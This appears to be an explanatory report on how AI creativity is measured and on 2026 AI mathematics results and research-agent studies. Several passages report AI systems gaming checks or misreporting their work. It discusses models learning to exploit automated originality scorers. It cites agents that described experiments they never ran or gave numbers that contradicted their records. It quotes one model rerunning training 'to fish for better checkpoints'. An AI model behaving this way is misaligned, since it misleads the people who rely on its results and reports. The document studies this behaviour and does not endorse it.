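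The creativity score contains some information that the general scores lack. Models with higher scores on *AGC-Bench* agreed more closely with people about which answers were creative, and this was partly true even among models with similar knowledge and reasoning scores.

An experiment within individual models suggests that creativity and reasoning improve somewhat differently. When Beaty and colleagues told 18 models to "be creative" rather than "be effective" on five tasks that people had also taken, creativity scores rose by 1.4 standard deviations, measured against how much the change varied between models. Turning on written reasoning in 10 other models raised scores by only 0.34 standard deviations. Written reasoning has produced large gains on capability indexes, as the difference between GPT-4o and o1 shows, so some of those gains probably don't carry over to originality. However,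 the creativity scores were based on embeddings and may have missed improvements in quality. The best person outscored the best model on these tasks.

By contrast, models with higher MMLU-Pro scores tend to give less varied answers. The correlation is −0.59, which means that the higher-scoring model in a pair would give the more varied answers only about 30 percent of the time. This doesn't show that general ability reduces variety, because the strongest models have usually had the most post-training, which may both raise their benchmark scores and narrow their answers. A developer who trained for variety could perhaps produce a model with high scores and varied answers.

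These conclusions hold for models from the first half of 2026. *AGC-Bench* includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the 15 models in Schaeffer's study repeated themselves about as much as Jiang's did, with an average similarity of 0.805. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later, and their responses could be more or less varied.

### Training models to score well

If developers care about an originality score, they can train models to raise it. The program that scored 94.1 on the Divergent Association Task shows how far a model could raise this kind of score without becoming more creative. Rewarding rare wording would make a model use more of it, but the result might be nonsense. Models trained with Creative Preference Optimization produced low-quality work in Wang's tests, which is a warning about training for originality, although they might have done better on tasks closer to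 their training.

Measures of variety have the same weakness. The program that sorts answers in *NoveltyBench* agreed with human labels 79 percent of the time, so a model trained heavily to raise its score could learn which superficial changes the program wrongly counts as new ideas.

Expert panels are harder to exploit because their members can notice a trick and stop rewarding it, but they are too slow and expensive to provide the thousands of ratings that training needs. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, carrying out and reviewing 43 ideas cost about $120,000, not counting the computing. A developer can instead train a model to imitate the experts and use its ratings as the reward. *AGC-Bench* includes a similar judge, though it was trained on 48,299 ratings by other models. Its ratings correlated at 0.83 with those of leading models on benchmarks it hadn't seen. But an imitation like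 this is again a fixed score, so a model trained against it can learn to exploit its mistakes.

Human judges can misjudge originality too. Ordinary readers have preferred pleasant poems to original ones, and experts have overrated AI-generated research ideas before anyone tried them. A panel is most useful when its members know the field and can see how the work turned out.

Later adoption is even harder to fake, since other people have to spend time and money on the idea. Si's team let the researchers keep the projects they had worked on, and several developed them into papers for submission. But adoption also depends on publicity, and a mediocre idea from a famous company may spread faster than a good one from an unknown researcher. Adoption can also take years, and the model that produced the idea may no longer be in use by then. If AI agents start choosing research projects, models could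 also inflate adoption counts by using one another's ideas.

Developers could use automated originality scores during training and have expert panels rate the model's work occasionally, without ever training on the panels' ratings. If the automated scores kept rising while the experts' ratings stayed flat, the model would probably be learning to exploit the automated scoring.

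## What do the discoveries and failures of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, sometimes with ideas that experts considered new. Models from the same year did badly when researchers had them carry out an open-ended study or choose between research proposals, and no capability score predicted this pattern of successes and failures.

These results test creativity more directly than originality scores do. A model can't have learned the solution to an open problem from the web, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on how original it sounds.

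### The main results in mathematics

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. The table lists some of the best-known AI results from then until early December.

| Date | Problem | Answer | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture | True | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False | OpenAI, and separately Anthropic |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | True | Anthropic |
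| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | True | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication | 9/4 | OpenAI |
| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem | No | Anthropic |

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their average pattern. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, got the company's models to prove a more general version of the hypothesis. The proof comes with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

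The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every combination takes up to $2^n$ steps. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps grows exponentially with $n$ for every method, and researchers had relied on this to argue that many other problems are hard. Lance Fortnow's October post *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that OpenAI's refutation included a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, a Claude model had found the core of the company's refutation on 16 October with no human input.

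When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades, is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude's five-page paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace. The site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in December that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers.

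djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the scale of the change by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

The count is also evidence against the suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which sometimes takes more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a share of about a fifth for OpenAI's October release (78 of 372).

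djbinder's ranking measures how well known a problem is, not how original its solution is, so judging originality means looking at the proofs.

### The Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about a colouring puzzle in which the solver has to give each point in a network one of $k$ colours. Every link between two points has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. One rule might pair red with blue, blue with green, and green with red.

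If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. The solver tries each colour at one point, and the rules then determine the colours of all the points connected to it. The conjecture is that the puzzle becomes very hard when even a few rules have to be broken. A puzzle's value is the largest share of the rules that any colouring satisfies. For every small number $\varepsilon$, if there are enough colours, it is conjectured to be NP-hard to tell a puzzle with a value of at least $1-\varepsilon$ from one with a value of at most $\varepsilon$. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most experts think have none. So if the conjecture is true and there are enough colours, probably no fast method can always find a colouring that satisfies more than 1 percent of the rules, even when some colouring satisfies 99 percent.

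The conjecture matters because it implies that the best known approximate methods for dozens of other problems can't be improved. Experts disagreed about whether it was true, as Aaronson noted in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research*. The closest people had come to proving it was a 2018 result by Khot, Minzer and Safra. Windows on Theory's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) explains that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles with a value of about 1/2 from puzzles with a value near 0, but the full conjecture required the same for puzzles with a value of nearly 1.

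Proofs in this area translate a known hard problem into a puzzle, usually with a code that represents each possible answer to a small part of the problem as a long table of 0s and 1s. The best-known example is the long code. With four possible answers, each table has 16 entries, one for each string of four binary digits, and the table for answer 3 records the third digit of every string.

A noise test checks whether a table encodes an answer. It picks a string at random, flips each digit with a small probability, and compares the table's entries for the original and altered strings. If that probability is 1 percent, the two entries agree 99 percent of the time in a table that encodes an answer, but only about 94 percent of the time, for long strings, in a table that records which digit is in the majority. Because the test uses only two entries, each comparison can be turned into a rule linking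 two points.

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes text messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, about OpenAI's proof. Moshkovitz is a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", using a "crazy recursive construction". The new code is neither the long code nor the short code, a more compact alternative. She had expected a more natural code, the half-space code, to work, and she thinks it still might.

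She also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. She asked GPT-6 Astra what one part of the construction was supposed to achieve, and it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer. Lean has checked that the proof is correct, so these complaints are only about how hard it is to understand.

### How creative were the proofs?

The Unique Games proof meets the standard definition of creativity, since the code is new to history and settles an important question. It also passes patent law's test of not being obvious to a skilled person, as several experts, including Moshkovitz, had tried and failed. OpenAI's release included solutions to several problems in percolation theory, the study of how connections spread through random networks. Häggström had worked hard on these problems in the 1990s and early 2000s without success, as he describes in *What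 I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026).

In Boden's terms, the Unique Games proof looks mostly like exploration. It uses the field's usual strategy of building a code and a noise test, but in a way that nobody had tried. Researchers were still exploring the same area. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

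OpenAI's solutions also include a clear example of combination. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that two of OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions use this trick on problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick was already known, but its use on these two problems was new. This is fairly good evidence against Wolf's 2025 complaint that models weren't producing knowledge by connecting unrelated facts.

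It is harder to say whether any of the proofs changed a conceptual space. The best candidates are results that contradicted what experts believed. Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers by the school method takes about $n^3$ steps, and by October the best published methods took about $n^{2.37}$. Many experts were confident that better methods could get arbitrarily close to $n^2$. OpenAI's October release included a method that uses a completely different approach and takes about $n^{9/4}$ steps. In November the company proved that no method can have a smaller exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more shocked by the proof than by the method, because he had never expected that ruling out faster methods would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous problem in his field.

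Still, an answer can be unexpected without introducing a new way of thinking. People had been asking for the exponent since the late 1960s, and OpenAI's proof answers the question in the same terms. Kekulé's ring, by contrast, changed what chemists counted as a possible molecule. If mathematicians adopt the techniques in these proofs and start asking questions they couldn't have asked before, there will be a better case that the proofs changed a conceptual space. It is too early to tell, since hardly anyone had understood the October proofs when OpenAI released them.

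Mathematicians disagree more about how valuable the proofs are than about whether they are new. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By that standard, a correct proof that nobody can follow achieves only part of its purpose. Three days after the release, Aaronson said he had no doubt that mathematicians would find all sorts of uses for the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers once they understood them. If he is right, the value Bessis is looking for may still appear later.

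### Research projects that went badly

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Both rejected it, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

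The agents had plenty of ideas at the beginning. The original authors found the first hypotheses interesting and similar to their own early approaches, and they gave the finished papers 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, no lower than their marks on any other criterion. The agents struggled when experiments failed. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, often after tests too small to justify it. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. One of the original authors said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

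Kirgis and colleagues describe this partly as a lack of creative problem-solving, but some of their co-authors blame poor judgement or getting stuck on an early belief. A creativity score might not have detected the problem in any of these cases, because most creativity tests only ask for ideas.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. However, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes with different software. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a larger test, in which scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished directions for follow-up research and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

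In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which hadn't seen SDPO, each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for that. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

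Both models also repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If chance gives scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above average.

The models failed partly because they struggled to carry out ideas. Newer models that probably had SDPO in their training data still didn't match it, and neither did any model that Epoch AI gave the paper to. A low score on this test therefore doesn't separate the quality of a model's ideas from its ability to carry them out.

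### Choosing between ideas

A researcher also needs to recognise which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude, and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers held strong and consistent views. They then asked models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reported that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

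With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 percent of runs, so the results can't establish that the newer models are worse than Fable 5. They do suggest that the advances that produced the autumn's proofs did not greatly improve this kind of judgement.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports somewhat better results. The best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose correctly in 59.7 percent of research and engineering decisions. A decision counted as correct only if the model chose the right option in both orders of presentation, which a model guessing at random each time would do 25 percent of the time.

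*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models usually identified the topics that a field would work on, but seldom the specific approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI generally gave the lowest ratings to the most original ones, those with no human counterpart, which suggests that few of these were good ideas that people had overlooked.

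### Research projects that went well

AI has also done better than experts at some kinds of research. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable faults in small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

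*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results when someone else has set the problem. A model that reaches an expert's score with half as much computing for its experiments is rated twice as good. The models' ratings doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, a rate of 1.8-fold a year, and have doubled about every three months since then, a rate of 16-fold a year.

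Hall and Myers report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) that models now exceed the human expert baseline on Jaffe and Sherburn's measure. Their own test compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

### Why mathematics went better

Part of the explanation is that a computer can check a proof. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean certificate. Someone still has to confirm that the statement given to Lean matches the original problem, which nobody had done at that time. OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others.

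A check is much help only if it is precise and takes little computing time. Kirgis's agents got feedback from AI reviewers about fifteen times, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But a reviewer can call an experiment unconvincing without identifying a better one. Owen and Bye's models had a numerical score to aim for, but each attempt took many hours of processor time, and luck could affect the result. Chen Yueh-Han's agents worked on small models and measurable faults, so they could test many ideas. frmsaul (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving.

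The number of attempts also makes mathematics look more different from other research than it is. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI hadn't disclosed its failure rates or how it had selected the problems. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. The company says that it fully solved 63 percent of a group of 372, or about 234 problems, which is roughly 6 percent of the 4,000.

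That is a very high rate for major open problems, but the system still failed far more often than it succeeded. If agents had a 6 percent chance of writing an acceptable research paper, two attempts would both fail 88 percent of the time, so Kirgis's two rejections are consistent with a success rate like the one in mathematics. The results of *Into the Unknown* don't fit that rate, because its 135 attempts, if independent, would all fail only about once in 4,000 trials.

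OpenAI's results didn't depend on an enormous search for each problem. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took the equivalent of three hours' ordinary use of OpenAI's top subscription, or very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing.

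People had also chosen the problems. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes the new way of doing mathematics as finding an open problem that a respected mathematician thought worth writing down, then pasting it into a model. That mathematician has already judged the problem important and stated exactly what would count as an answer. djbinder's ranking can only include problems like this, because papers can't mention a question that nobody has asked. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to think about "what the good conjectures should be in the first place".

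When agents choose their own questions, the results have so far been modest. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that produced five finished papers on questions it chose itself, without research input from people. AI reviewers considered the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low.

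Human choice of problems can't explain everything, because Kirgis's agents also received their questions from experts and still failed. A long proof also requires its author to choose smaller problems along the way. Nobody told OpenAI's model to look for a new recursive code, so it had to find that problem as well as solve it. It could use the larger question to judge whether the smaller one was worth solving.

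### Did any number forecast this?

Pachocki linked a loss of about 0.76 to new mathematics only after the results had arrived, so the link doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point, quoted on thezvi, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Experts who weren't using loss to make forecasts didn't do much better. The mathematician Xiaolei Wu had expected something like the October release to come about a year later than it did. The night before Aaronson learned of the Riemann proof, someone at dinner asked him whether it was still several years away, and he replied that nobody could be sure of such things any more.

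A capability index could not have made this forecast either. Epoch AI's index assigns each benchmark a difficulty only after models have been tested on it. Nobody had estimated how hard a model would find it to prove the Unique Games Conjecture or to choose the better of two proposals. Most people would have guessed that the proof was far harder, since human researchers can choose between proposals fairly well but had failed to prove the conjecture for more than twenty years.

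One could keep the single scale by deciding afterwards that judging proposals is the harder task for AI. Models should then gradually get better at it as their index scores rise. The November results on TASTE show no sign of this, but the test is too small to rule it out. A high index score doesn't guarantee good work on more ordinary tasks either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index both fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

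There is some evidence that a general measure of capability tracks part of what happened in 2026. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, on the same day, with slightly different bounds. Two companies are unlikely to solve a problem from the 1970s within hours of each other unless their models have reached a similar general level, although OpenAI may have been holding its proof back until Anthropic published. Progress on *TasteVal* also sped up in December 2025, around when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. But *TasteVal* covers experiments on problems set by people, so the coincidence is weak evidence about how well models choose questions.

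To test fairly whether loss forecasts a model's abilities, Pachocki and his critics would have to write down their predictions before OpenAI's models reach a loss of about 0.70, where he expects transformative abilities. Each side could predict which open problems the models will solve, how often an agent's paper will satisfy the experts who posed its question, and what the models will score on a larger version of TASTE.
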